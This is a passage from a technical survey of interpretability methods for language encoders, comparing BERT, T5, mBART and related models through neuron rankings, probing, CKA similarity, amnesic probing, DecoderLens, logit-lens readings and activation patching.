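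Models can rank differently by number of neurons than by share of neurons. Predicting CCG supertags takes fewer neurons in ELMo than in BERT, but more than twice the share of the model's neurons. For T5-base, the share would also depend on whether the decoder is included. Its encoder has 9,984 neurons, counted this way. If 400 of them sufficed for part of speech, that would be 4% of the encoder but 2% of the whole model.

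More than one small set of neurons may also be sufficient for a task. When the researchers kept a fifth of BERT's neurons and set the rest to zero, without retraining, the top-ranked fifth scored 75% on CCG supertags and a random fifth scored 71%. The ranking hardly matters for this task because the information is so redundant. It matters much more for part of speech, where the top fifth scored 90% and a random fifth scored 28%.

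### When the ranking reflects the probe

A small set of neurons may do well because the ranking is good or because the classifier using it is good. Many studies rank and test with the same probe, so they can't distinguish the two. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated them on multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual RoBERTa. They compared three rankings. One uses the weights of a linear probe, much as above. Another uses a Gaussian probe, which models the neurons' values with bell curves and adds, at each step, the neuron that improves its predictions most. Their own ranking needs no probe. It averages the vectors of all words with label $z$ into $q(z)$ and orders the neurons by how far these averages lie apart:

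$$r=\sum_{z,z'}\lvert q(z)-q(z')\rvert .$$

They tested both the linear and the Gaussian probe with each ranking, its reverse, and a random order, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. In almost half of these, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. Each probe sometimes did better with neurons from a random or even a reversed order than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. With few neurons, the linear probe also did better on the Gaussian ranking than on its own.

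If one study ranked BERT's neurons with a Gaussian probe and another ranked T5's with a linear probe, comparing their results could show a large difference in how concentrated a property is even if there was none. Using the same probe for both models helps but may not be enough. The Gaussian probe does badly when the activations of informative neurons don't follow a bell curve, which could happen more often in one model than in the other. The probe-free ranking avoids that problem, but it favours neurons with large values because it measures differences in raw units. Dividing each difference by the neuron's standard deviation would correct this.

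Antverg and Belinkov also found that the neurons from which a probe can best read a property differ from those the model uses for it. The probe-free ranking did worse than the other two in most probing tests, but in multilingual BERT it was the best at finding neurons that changed the model's predictions.

Some comparisons count inactive neurons instead of using a ranking. In *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) call a value inactive if it lies within 0.01 of zero, and report the share of inactive values in the layer that has the most. This share averages 27.6% across five decoder-only models and is 3.9% for BERT-base, the only encoder tested. However, one of the decoders, BLOOM, has a lower share than BERT-base (3.6%). The fixed threshold is also a problem, because dividing all of a model's values by ten would raise its count without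 removing any information.

The paper's other main measure, attention entropy, describes how widely attention spreads. Moghadasi and Ghaderi sum it over all the tokens of a prompt, so long prompts score higher. They used two prompts for each kind of task, and the category with the lowest entropy has prompts as short as "Explain photosynthesis." Encoders also score higher than decoders when attention is equally even. For ten tokens with perfectly even attention, the sum is 23.0 in an encoder but 15.1 in a decoder, because early tokens in a decoder have few tokens to attend to. These results don't support a claim about architecture, and they don't cover encoder-decoder models.

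### Five multilingual encoders

*RuSentEval* (Mikhailov, Taktasheva and colleagues, 2021) applied probing, neuron ranking and similarity measures to the same five 12-layer encoders. Four are encoder-only models: multilingual BERT (M-BERT), XLM-R, MiniLM (a distilled model with XLM-R's tokenizer) and LaBSE (which also learns from pairs of translated sentences). The fifth is mBART's encoder, used without its decoder.

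Their data covers 14 Russian tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, and they added ten English tasks from an existing collection. At every layer, they averaged the token vectors of each sentence and trained a linear probe and a small neural network on the averages. The table gives the linear probe's best accuracy, with the layer in brackets.

| Task | M-BERT | LaBSE | XLM-R | MiniLM | mBART encoder |
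|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order, Russian | 81.8 (10) | 82.6 (5) | 86.9 (9) | 80.5 (9) | 78.6 (12) |
| Word order, English | 84.8 (8) | 84.4 (5) | 85.7 (10) | 79.3 (8) | 83.8 (12) |
| Depth of syntax tree, Russian | 44.7 (6) | 46.1 (4) | 46.5 (5) | 44.8 (7) | 45.8 (11) |
| Depth of syntax tree, English | 41.2 (5) | 42.7 (5) | 41.8 (7) | 40.9 (7) | 41.2 (12) |
| Omitted verb, Russian | 85.2 (7) | 89.7 (8) | 94.1 (8) | 91.1 (9) | 85.6 (12) |
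| No grammatical subject, Russian | 91.6 (7) | 92.0 (6) | 92.6 (4) | 88.4 (6) | 85.7 (12) |
| Coordinate or subordinate clause, Russian | 98.8 (7) | 99.3 (4) | 99.3 (6) | 98.6 (5) | 98.8 (7) |
| Number of the subject, Russian | 90.5 (7) | 92.9 (3) | 94.9 (11) | 94.2 (12) | 93.1 (10) |
| Sentence length, Russian | 91.3 (2) | 93.3 (1) | 94.5 (2) | 94.1 (2) | 96.2 (4) |
| Sentence length, English | 96.3 (2) | 96.6 (1) | 95.8 (2) | 96.1 (3) | 97.3 (3) |

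The paper's main table and appendix list M-BERT's two word-order scores in opposite order. The table here follows the appendix, because the neural probe also does better on English (83.1) than on Russian (81.5).

In the word-order task, the probe has to detect reversed neighbouring words. Russian word order is flexible, so Mikhailov and colleagues made only changes that break the grammar, such as moving a preposition behind its noun. mBART's score peaks at layer 12 in both languages, while the other encoders peak between layers 5 and 10. mBART also peaks at layer 11 or 12 on tree depth, omitted verbs and missing subjects, but it peaks at layer 7 on clause type, so not all of its syntactic peaks are late.

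Some tasks reveal little about any encoder. An average of fastText word vectors, which ignore context, scores 95.0% on predicting whether a Russian subject is singular or plural, slightly more than the best encoder. Russian marks number in its word endings, so the probe may work without identifying which noun is the subject. On Russian word order, the same baseline scores 53.2%, close to guessing, so mBART's late peak on that task is more informative.

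The encoders also differ in how long they retain information about sentence length. In all five, this information peaks in the first four layers. It then fades in the four encoder-only models but persists through most of mBART's layers, which may be useful to a decoder that has to reproduce the whole text. Voita and colleagues found a related pattern in their translation encoder, where word position remained detectable up to the last layer.

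Mikhailov and colleagues then ranked all the neurons in each encoder using Durrani and colleagues' method and counted how many of the top 20% were in each layer. For sentence length, the top neurons were spread over all layers in mBART but were mostly in layers 1 to 4 in the other encoders. For word order, they were concentrated in layer 12 in mBART, in the middle and upper layers in M-BERT, XLM-R and MiniLM, and in a few lower layers in LaBSE. These results agree with the layer-by-layer results partly because both methods train linear classifiers on the same vectors.

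### Could normalisation cause mBART's late peaks?

mBART is also the only one of the five encoders that normalises before each sub-layer and once more on top of the stack. The other four follow BERT, so the study can't separate the effect of a decoder from that of normalisation. If the software stored mBART's last layer after the extra step, as it does for T5, the probes saw 11 layers of un-normalised vectors and one normalised layer. The last layer could then have an advantage in accessibility alone. Mikhailov and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

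Their neural probe is a partial check because it can extract information that a linear probe cannot. The table lists every task on which the linear probe peaked at layer 11 or 12 of mBART.

| Task | Linear probe | Neural probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word order, Russian | 78.6 (12) | 78.8 (12) |
| Word order, English | 83.8 (12) | 84.4 (12) |
| Swapped clauses, English | 69.4 (12) | 67.8 (10) |
| Replaced word, English | 62.3 (12) | 61.7 (11) |
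| Depth of syntax tree, Russian | 45.8 (11) | 46.0 (7) |
| Depth of syntax tree, English | 41.2 (12) | 45.3 (10) |
| Omitted verb, Russian | 85.6 (12) | 83.1 (9) |
| No grammatical subject, Russian | 85.7 (12) | 89.4 (9) |

Six of the eight peaks move to an earlier layer with the neural probe. For missing subjects and English tree depth, accuracy also rises by about four points, so earlier layers contained information the linear probe couldn't use. For omitted verbs and swapped clauses, the neural probe scores lower, and its earlier peaks may only reflect poor training. The word order peak stays at layer 12 with both probes and is the best candidate for a real difference, though normalisation could have helped both probes there. Probing layer 12 before its final normalisation would show whether it did.

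The neuron ranking is more sensitive to differences in scale because it comes from one classifier, with one penalty, trained on all the layers at once. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers and recommend standardising each neuron first. Mikhailov and colleagues don't mention doing so. Scale alone can't explain all of mBART's results, though. If it did, the normalised layer would get the largest weights in every task, but the top neurons for sentence length are spread over all layers and those for tree depth lie mostly in layers 7 to 11.

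### Different neurons, similar layers

Similarity measures compare two layers without any labels. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors of two models for the same sentences, with one row per sentence and one column per neuron, and subtract the mean from each column. Maximum neuron correlation finds the best partner in $Y$ for each of the $p$ neurons in $X$ and averages the results:

$$\text{maxcorr}(X,Y)=\frac1p\sum_{k=1}^{p}\max_m\,\rho(x_k,y_m),$$

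where $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which comes from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compares the layers as wholes:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is high when sentences that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1 and allows models of different widths.

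Mikhailov and colleagues found low neuron correlations between different encoders but high CKA for most pairs. This looks contradictory, but a small example shows how both can hold. Suppose model A has two independent neurons, $a$ and $b$, with variance 1. Model B contains the same information rotated by 45 degrees:

$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Neuron $a$ has a correlation of $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ with both $u$ and $v$, so no neuron in B matches it well. The four covariances between the models are $\pm1/\sqrt2$, and their squares add up to 2, which is the numerator of CKA. The denominator is $\sqrt2\times\sqrt2=2$, so CKA is exactly 1. The gap between the two measures grows with width. After a random rotation of 768 such neurons, the average best correlation is about 0.12, while CKA is still 1.

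Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, had reported the same combination for ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet. They also measured how well a linear combination of one model's neurons could predict each neuron of another. This measure gave the highest similarities between models, as expected if the models hold much of the same information along different axes. Both studies found high neuron correlations between layers of the same model, partly because the residual connection passes each dimension to the same position in the next layer.

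Not every pair of encoders in RuSentEval had high CKA. M-BERT was less similar to the others in layers 1 to 3 and 10 to 12, and mBART was less similar in layers 10 and 11. The two also differed from each other from layer 3 to layer 11. Because M-BERT also differs from other encoder-only models, these results aren't clear evidence of an effect of mBART's decoder.

mBART's low similarity in layers 10 and 11, but apparently not in layer 12, is what one would expect if a few large dimensions dominated its upper layers until the final normalisation reduced them. CKA is very sensitive to such dimensions.

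### What a CKA score can hide

Suppose a layer has 768 independent neurons of equal variance. Multiplying one neuron's activations by ten removes no information, but the CKA between the old and new versions of the layer is only 0.30. The canonical correlations all remain 1.

The opposite error is possible too. Suppose two models share one neuron with variance 100, while their other 767 neurons have variance 1 and are unrelated. CKA is then

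$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+767}\approx0.93,$$

even though the shared neuron accounts for only 12% of each model's variance. If that neuron encodes sentence length, the two models may look almost identical while agreeing on nothing else. Computing CKA again after standardising the neurons, or after removing the strongest direction, would reveal either problem.

Small samples also inflate the score. By the formula above, two unrelated models with 768 equal-variance neurons each get a CKA of about 0.43 on 1,000 sentences. Real vectors vary along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller. It could still matter in RuSentEval, which took 1,000 sentences from the test set of each shared task. Shuffling one model's sentences and recomputing CKA shows how much similarity arises by chance, and an unbiased estimator removes most of this chance similarity.

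A CKA score also needs a baseline from models trained with different random seeds, like the one Voita and colleagues measured for canonical correlation. Neither Mikhailov and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues have such a baseline for their measures.

Untrained models are a useful second baseline. Wu and colleagues found that even with random weights, GPT-2 models and XLNet models each resembled their own family more than the other. The bottom layers of trained models were also similar to many layers of random ones. Some similarity therefore comes from the models' design and the shared input, not from training.

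### BERT and a translation encoder

Vázquez, Celikkanat and colleagues (2021), in *On the differences between BERT and MT encoder spaces*, asked why BERT does not work well when it simply replaces the encoder of a translation system. They compared BERT-base with the encoder of a released English-German model, which has six layers and a width of 512. They used projection-weighted canonical correlation and representational similarity analysis. The second method calculates the similarity of every pair of examples within each model, then correlates the results between the two models. Both methods found that similarity was highest in the lower layers and fell towards the top, with BERT's last layer the least similar to the translation encoder.

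The two encoders also change differently with depth. In BERT, the cosine similarity between random words rises gradually, apart from a slight drop in the last layer. In the translation encoder, it stays low through the middle layers and jumps in the last layer. Vázquez and colleagues also measured how similar a word's vectors are across sentences, then subtracted the similarity between random words. This corrected similarity drops sharply in the translation encoder's last layer, which they interpret as a sudden influence of context just before the decoder.

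The correction could produce part of that drop. For example, if a word's similarity to itself stays at 0.9 while the similarity between random words rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the corrected value falls from 0.8 to 0.4, even though the word's own vectors are as similar as before. The researchers recognise this problem in the embedding layer, where random words are also highly similar, but not in the last layer.

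They next tried to turn BERT into a translation encoder. One version of BERT learned to match the translation encoder's vectors for the same words, another was fine-tuned together with the translation decoder, and a third combined the two methods. The table gives BLEU scores on one set of transcribed talks and two sets of news text.

| Encoder | Talks | News 2014 | News 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original translation encoder | 33.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
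| BERT, matched | 21.4 | 18.1 | 18.9 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 33.8 | 23.9 | 28.0 |
| BERT, matched and fine-tuned | 34.1 | 25.0 | 29.2 |

Matching made BERT especially similar to the translation encoder by both similarity measures, yet this version translated worst. The test isn't entirely fair, because fine-tuning used three times as much data and could also adapt the decoder. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a high similarity score as proof that two encoders can do the same job.

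The large difference between BERT and the translation encoder doesn't contradict Voita and colleagues' finding that a masked model and a translation encoder were relatively similar. They judged that similarity against a left-to-right model and against models trained with different random seeds, but Vázquez and colleagues had neither baseline. The released models also differ in training data, depth and width.

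### Facts and features in the feed-forward layer

Other studies look at single feed-forward units. If $k_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ and $v_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, the layer computes

$$\text{FFN}(x)=\sum_i g(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i .$$

The key $k_i$ determines which inputs activate unit $i$, and the value $v_i$ is what the unit adds to the token's vector. Sajjad and colleagues describe how Dai and colleagues used this idea in 2021 to look for "knowledge neurons", units that express a particular fact. For a prompt such as "The capital of France is ■", integrated gradients can score each unit by raising its activation from zero to its actual value and adding up the effect on the probability of "Paris". The score measures how much a unit matters for this answer but doesn't identify the concept it has learned.

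Applying the method to T5 requires choosing whether to score units in the encoder, the decoder or both. BERT has only an encoder, and its units at the masked position feed fairly directly into the prediction. T5's encoder units can affect the answer only through cross-attention. Counting only those units could make T5 appear to store fewer facts than BERT when its decoder holds the rest. It would be fairer to score both stacks and report how the total effect divides between them.

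More recent work often replaces the model's own neurons with learned features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that reconstructs a vector $x$ as

$$\hat x=\operatorname{ReLU}(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}})\,W_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where training keeps most of the values after the ReLU at zero. Each of these values is a feature with its own direction, which need not lie along any neuron. This could solve the problem in the rotation example. If $a$ and $b$ are each active only occasionally, an autoencoder might recover them from both models, even though $u$ and $v$ match neither.

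Whether the recovered features belong to the model is less certain. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoder features with plain feed-forward units in five decoder-only models. In one test, a classifier predicted properties such as sentiment from a few features. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it scored 0.85 with the autoencoder, 0.83 with the plain units and 0.80 with the units of an untrained model. The paper also examined transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. Most of a transcoder's features had no similar counterpart in that layer.

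If features often fail to reflect the model they come from, a failure to match features between BERT and T5 would be hard to interpret. The results of Ye and colleagues suggest which controls such a comparison needs, although they did not study encoders or match features between models. A researcher could train one autoencoder on BERT and one on T5's encoder, run both on the same sentences, and pair the features whose activations correlate most across whole words. Training a second autoencoder for each model with another seed would show how many features match even when the model is the same. Autoencoders for untrained copies of BERT and T5 would show how many pairs come from the input alone.

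## Interventions and readings through the model's own output

Equal probe scores for BERT and T5 do not show that either model uses the information. Suppose a direction $u$ in the vector for "cabinet" records that the subject, "keys", is plural. If the rest of the model reads this vector $x$ only through a matrix $W$, and $uW=0$, then

$$(x+cu)W=xW$$

for any number $c$. A probe can find the information, but changing it cannot change the prediction. Unused information of this kind is easy to come by, because the residual connection carries features forward even when no later layer needs them. To find out whether a model uses a property, a researcher has to change the internal state and see whether the output changes.

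### Removing a property from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested BERT-base by removing information about chosen properties from its top-layer vectors. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, and projected the vectors to remove the directions it used. For a single direction $u$ of length 1, the projection is $x'=x-(xu^{\top})u$. They then trained a new classifier on the result, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a classifier did at most one point better than always guessing the most common label. They passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction head. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

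The table gives the results for masked words, in per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words predicted, intact | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78.3 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entity | 90.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
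| End of a phrase | 83.2 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

A probe identifies the start of a phrase about as accurately as it identifies the 12 parts of speech. But removing phrase-start information lowers word-prediction accuracy by less than a point, while removing part-of-speech information lowers it by 24 points. The result for grammatical relations is uninformative because both the procedure and the control removed all the information in the vectors.

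The layers where a property is found also depend on the test. For masked words, a probe predicts part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing part-of-speech information does the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12.

The original removal method was too destructive. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on visible words, which BERT reproduces 94.1% of the time. After they used the original method to remove information about the 45 parts of speech, BERT reproduced 14.6% of the words, but removing the same number of random directions left only 4.9%. That comparison gives no evidence that BERT uses part of speech. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector of that class and the average of the rest. After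 mean projection, BERT still reproduced 65.4% of the words, compared with 93.9% after removing random directions. So BERT does seem to use part of speech, but much of the damage from the original method came from losing other information.

On T5, one could remove a property from all the encoder's final states and measure the probability of the first word after the sentinel. The drop in probability would not be directly comparable with BERT's, because BERT has only a small head after its top layer, while T5 has a whole decoder that might rebuild the property from what remains. Layers within BERT can also rebuild a property. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, later layers recovered most of it for unmasked words. A fairer test would remove the property from a middle layer of BERT, so that both models have several layers left after the removal.

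### Reading an encoder through its decoder

Instead of training a probe, a researcher can read a state with the part of the model that normally receives it. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, did this for encoder-decoder models. If $\operatorname{Enc}_i(w)$ is the output of encoder layer $i$ for input $w$, and $n$ is the last layer, the normal output and the lens output are

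$$\operatorname{Dec}\big(f(\operatorname{Enc}_n(w))\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\operatorname{Dec}\big(f(\operatorname{Enc}_i(w))\big).$$

The function $f$ is whatever the model applies between the two stacks, often a final normalisation. The method has four steps:

1. Run the encoder up to layer $i$ and skip the layers above it.
2. Apply $f$ to the vectors of all input tokens.
3. Give these vectors to every cross-attention layer of the decoder, in place of the usual final states.
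4. Let the decoder generate text as usual, and read the text.

Applying $f$ at every layer requires no training. It also avoids comparing un-normalised middle layers with a normalised last layer, although the model learned $f$ only for the last layer.

The first test used Flan-T5, a version of T5 fine-tuned on instructions, in three sizes with 24 encoder layers each. Langedijk and colleagues asked for the capitals of all 193 UN member states. For Colombia, the 3-billion-parameter model repeated the question when its decoder read encoder layer 3 or 8, and answered "The capital of Colombia is Bogotá" when it read layer 12. It answered "Buenos Aires" when it read layer 19, and "bogota" when it read the last layer.

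All three model sizes did better from an intermediate layer than from the last when the questions had normal capitalisation, but the last layer was best when the questions were in lower case. The tokenizer splits 188 of the lower-case country names into several pieces, but only 87 of the capitalised ones, so the encoder may need more layers to combine the pieces of a name. If facts become readable at different layers in BERT and T5, that difference could also come from their tokenizers.

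The second test shows most clearly what the layers add. The researchers trained small models, with six layers per stack, to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. Reading from layer 3, the decoder could already solve simple conjunctions such as "a and not b". On formulas with "exactly one of", it often used a local rule, making a variable false if it appeared with "not" and true otherwise. For "exactly one of not-d and not-a", it wrongly made both variables false. Reading from layer 4, it correctly made a false and d true. With layer 3, the decoder produced such a local solution for at least one half of the formula in 87% of cases.

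The other tests used larger practical systems:

| Model | Task | What the decoder produced |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 600 million parameters, 12 encoder layers | Translation between English and five languages | Fluent but mostly unrelated text from the first layers; rapid improvement halfway up, except into Zulu and Xhosa |
| Whisper-medium, 24 encoder layers | Transcription and translation of speech in nine languages | Usually nothing from layers 1–7, then irrelevant words; transcription became accurate at lower layers than translation |

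In one recording, Whisper's output from layer 15 was correct except for "not news" in place of "not in use", an error that disappeared at layer 21. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that low and middle encoder layers solve simpler subtasks, while harder ones need the last layers. The logic results support this best, because the difficulty of the formulas was controlled. Langedijk and colleagues also warn of drift, meaning that an early layer may represent a feature in a form the decoder cannot use. An empty transcript from layer 7 therefore doesn't prove that the layer lacks the words.

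### BERT's prediction head on intermediate layers

BERT has no decoder to borrow, but its word-prediction head can read an intermediate layer. This is the encoder version of the logit lens, a method developed for GPT models that applies the output layer early. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, tried it on BERT with 24 layers. They masked one random word in each of 12,000 Wikipedia sentences, 9,000 for training and 3,000 for testing, and compared two readings of the vector $h^{\ell}$ at the masked position. One passes $h^{\ell}$ directly to the head. The other first applies a matrix $A_\ell$ that a linear regression fitted to predict the final vector:

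$$A_\ell=\arg\min_A\sum_s\lVert A\,h_s^{\ell}-h_s^{24}\rVert^2 .$$

One test measured how often the early reading's most probable word was among BERT's top one, five or ten final predictions. In the first ten layers, the direct reading scored close to zero on all three measures, while the reading through $A_\ell$ scored between 8% and 52%. From layer 3 onwards, the reading through $A_\ell$ matched BERT's top final prediction more than a quarter of the time.

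For "aldridge had shoulder surgery in ■", the direct reading of layer 12 ranked "cyclist" first. The mapped reading gave "2009" and four other years, and BERT's final predictions were months. Halfway through the model, the vector apparently already represented a date, but in a form the output head could not decode.

BERT's normalisation may partly explain the near-zero score for its early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), which introduced another learned mapping, describes both the tuned lens and the logit lens as designed mainly for models that normalise before each sub-layer. BERT normalises after each one, so the score is weak evidence that its early layers contain no prediction.

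Successfully reading information from a model's internal state doesn't show that the model uses it. *PatchLens* (2026), a project to make such methods accessible to non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked word, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word.

### Why the two readings are not equivalent

When Flan-T5's decoder outputs "Bogotá" from encoder layer 12, the encoder state may contain the answer, or it may contain only "Colombia" and "capital", with the decoder supplying the rest. DecoderLens cannot distinguish these cases. A decoder has many layers of its own, reads every input position, and can build on the words it has already generated, whereas BERT's head reads one vector and does little more than compare it with the vocabulary. If the information that "keys" is plural has not yet reached the masked position, BERT's head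 cannot use it, but T5's decoder can get it directly from the position of "keys". The same information could therefore appear many layers earlier in T5 than in BERT.

Xu, van Genabith and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*, used a much weaker reader on an encoder-decoder model. They froze an English-German translation model with six layers per stack and trained one matrix to map encoder states into the space of the decoder's output classifier. During training, they paired source words with German words using a learned mixture of the model's cross-attention weights. The classifier picked the right German token 40.7% of the time from the input embeddings, 49.2% from layer 6, and 23.7% from a random encoder.

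They also translated whole sentences this way, skipping the decoder's layers and keeping the English word order. The result scored 13.5 BLEU, compared with 33.3 for the full model. On single words, the scores were closer, at 48.6 and 62.0. The encoder states therefore hold much of the German vocabulary in a linearly readable form, while the full decoder adds word order and further word choices. DecoderLens output combines the encoder's and decoder's contributions without separating them.

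Each reading needs its own controls. For DecoderLens, one control is to replace the encoder states with random noise. When Langedijk and colleagues did this in the logic task, the decoder still wrote variables and truth values in the right order. On average, 29% of the 242 possible well-formed answers satisfy a formula, so choosing among them at random would score 29%, and the first two layers do no better. This control doesn't measure how much the decoder computes from real input. To measure that, one could train one copy of the decoder to answer from the input embeddings alone and another to answer from layer $i$, and count only the difference between their scores as the encoder's contribution.

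For BERT, the mapped reading of layer 0 provides a baseline with no extra work. At that layer, the vector at the masked position contains no information about the other words, so any success comes from guessing frequent words or from position. The reading at layer 3 is interesting only to the extent that it beats this baseline.

The best comparison would apply both readout methods to both encoders. Applying a linear map to the top layer before T5's decoder, as well as before BERT's head, would reduce the effect of drift. A new decoder can also be trained on a frozen BERT's output, much as Soltan and colleagues attached one to their masked encoder.

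### Bypassing attention in a translation decoder

Xu and colleagues also intervened in the decoder by skipping either self-attention to the German prefix or cross-attention to the English source, in one layer at a time. The residual connection carried the vector past the skipped step. They gave the decoder the correct German prefix and measured how accurately the next token could be read from the layer they had changed.

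| Decoder layer | Complete | Without self-attention | Without cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 26.1 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| 3 | 34.1 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
| 4 | 55.0 | 39.4 | 35.3 |
| 5 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.8 |
| 6 | 70.8 | 70.1 | 69.0 |

The two sources matter about equally in the first three layers, but losing cross-attention does more harm in the upper three. A Czech-English model gave similar results.

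Five lower layers have already attended to the source before layer 6, and the residual connection carries their results up, so the small losses at layer 6 don't mean that the decoder can do without the source. Skipping cross-attention in all layers at once would give a very different result. The experiment also stops at the altered layer, so it doesn't show whether later layers would compensate for the change before the model outputs a word. Only the self-attention half of the experiment is possible in BERT.

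### Swapping encoder states in BART and T5

Skipping a step shows that it matters but not what it contributes, whereas replacing a state with one from another input can test a more specific claim. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) used replacement to test whether BART and T5 keep track of a situation as a text describes it.

Each example in the Alchemy dataset lists the contents of several beakers, then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Researchers fine-tuned BART and T5 to write the next instruction. They then froze the encoders and trained a linear probe to predict a beaker's final contents from the vectors of its initial description. The probe was right for 75.0% of beakers with BART and 75.5% with T5. Assuming that nothing had changed gives 62.7%, and a probe on an untrained model gives 64.9%, so about ten points come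 from training.

Li and colleagues encoded two texts that began with the same description. The first ended with an instruction that empties beaker 1, and the second with an instruction that empties beaker 2. They then intervened on the first encoding by replacing its vectors for the description of beaker 2 with those from the second. The words in this description are identical in both texts, so the vectors differ only because of the surrounding context. If the new vectors encode that beaker 2 is now empty, the decoder should stop writing instructions that use either beaker.

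| Continuations consistent with both beakers being empty | BART | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| First text, unchanged | 20.4% | 37.9% |
| Second text, unchanged | 16.1% | 29.1% |
| First text with beaker 2 swapped | 57.7% | 75.4% |

The swap raised the rate by almost the same amount in both models, 37.3 points in BART and 37.5 in T5. T5's final score is much higher than BART's because it started much higher.

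This is good evidence that the decoders use the swapped vectors, but it is less clear what information they get from them. The vectors might encode that beaker 2 is empty, or only that an instruction has just mentioned it. Swapping in vectors from a text where beaker 2 is only partly drained would distinguish these explanations, because the beaker would be mentioned but still have liquid to use.

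The same swap at the top of BERT would not change its prediction, because BERT predicts a masked word from the vector at that position alone. A comparable test would have to swap the description's vectors in a lower layer and have BERT predict a masked word that depends on beaker 2.

### Activation patching in both kinds of model

Activation patching turns such swaps into a systematic search. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes it as three runs. A clean run stores the model's internal states. A corrupt run changes the input so that the model gives a different answer. A patched run repeats the corrupt one but inserts a single stored state, and how far this restores the original answer measures that state's contribution.

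To test subject-verb agreement, the clean input could be "The keys to the cabinet ■ on the table", and the corrupt input could replace "keys" with "key". A researcher would patch one layer and one position at a time and record the probability of "are". Both inputs must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

In BERT, one can patch the vector of each token at each layer, or the output of a single attention head or feed-forward layer. T5's encoder allows the same interventions, and in its decoder one can also patch the vectors of output positions or the output of a single cross-attention layer. When the decoder predicts the first word after the sentinel, the prefix is the same in both runs, so the decoder's states differ only because the source differs.

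The two models must give different curves for "keys". At BERT's top layer, patching this word has no effect at all, because the head reads only the masked position. The information has to move there before the last layer or go unused. In T5, every cross-attention layer of the decoder reads the final encoder state $e_j$ of "keys". If $e_j^{(l)}$ is the copy read by decoder layer $l$, a small change $\delta$ to this state changes the output $f$ by about

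$$\Delta f\approx\sum_{l=1}^{12}\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_j^{(l)}}\cdot\delta$$

in T5-base. Patching "keys" can therefore still restore the answer at the very top of T5's encoder. A chart might seem to show that BERT moves number information to the masked position while T5 leaves it on the noun, but the models' wiring alone could produce that difference. The fair comparison is how early the masked position, or T5's sentinel, begins to carry the number.

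One can also patch the copy for a single decoder layer. A weak effect may only mean that the other 11 copies still supply the corrupt information. The effects of the 12 separate patches also may not add up to the effect of patching all 12 copies at once.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows how information moves between positions in another kind of encoder, vision transformers that count objects in an image. Inserting the vector of a second object changed the count from one to two only in early layers. In the middle layers, patching the vector of an object that appeared in both the source and target images could change the count, so that vector evidently contained information about the whole image.

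In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) studied three BERT-based models that score how well a passage answers a search query. They found that relevance information gathers in the query's tokens and reaches the classification token only in the last few layers. One of the models, MiniLM, seemed to rely on signs that a passage was not relevant, so mechanisms can differ even among encoder-only models trained for the same job. Vast and colleagues cite patching studies of similar models, but they used gradients and removed components instead because they judged patching too demanding for a study of several models and datasets. The summary table in the survey by Palikhe and colleagues lists mechanistic methods only for decoder-only models.

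### A common measure of effect

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study that combines patching with blocked attention, cites Zhang and Nanda's finding that the choice of metric and corruption can change the conclusion of a patching experiment. This choice matters even more when comparing architectures. A common corruption is to add noise to the embeddings, but noise of a given size may disturb BERT and T5 to different degrees. Replacing a word in the input instead, such as "keys" with "key", gives both models the same change in the text.

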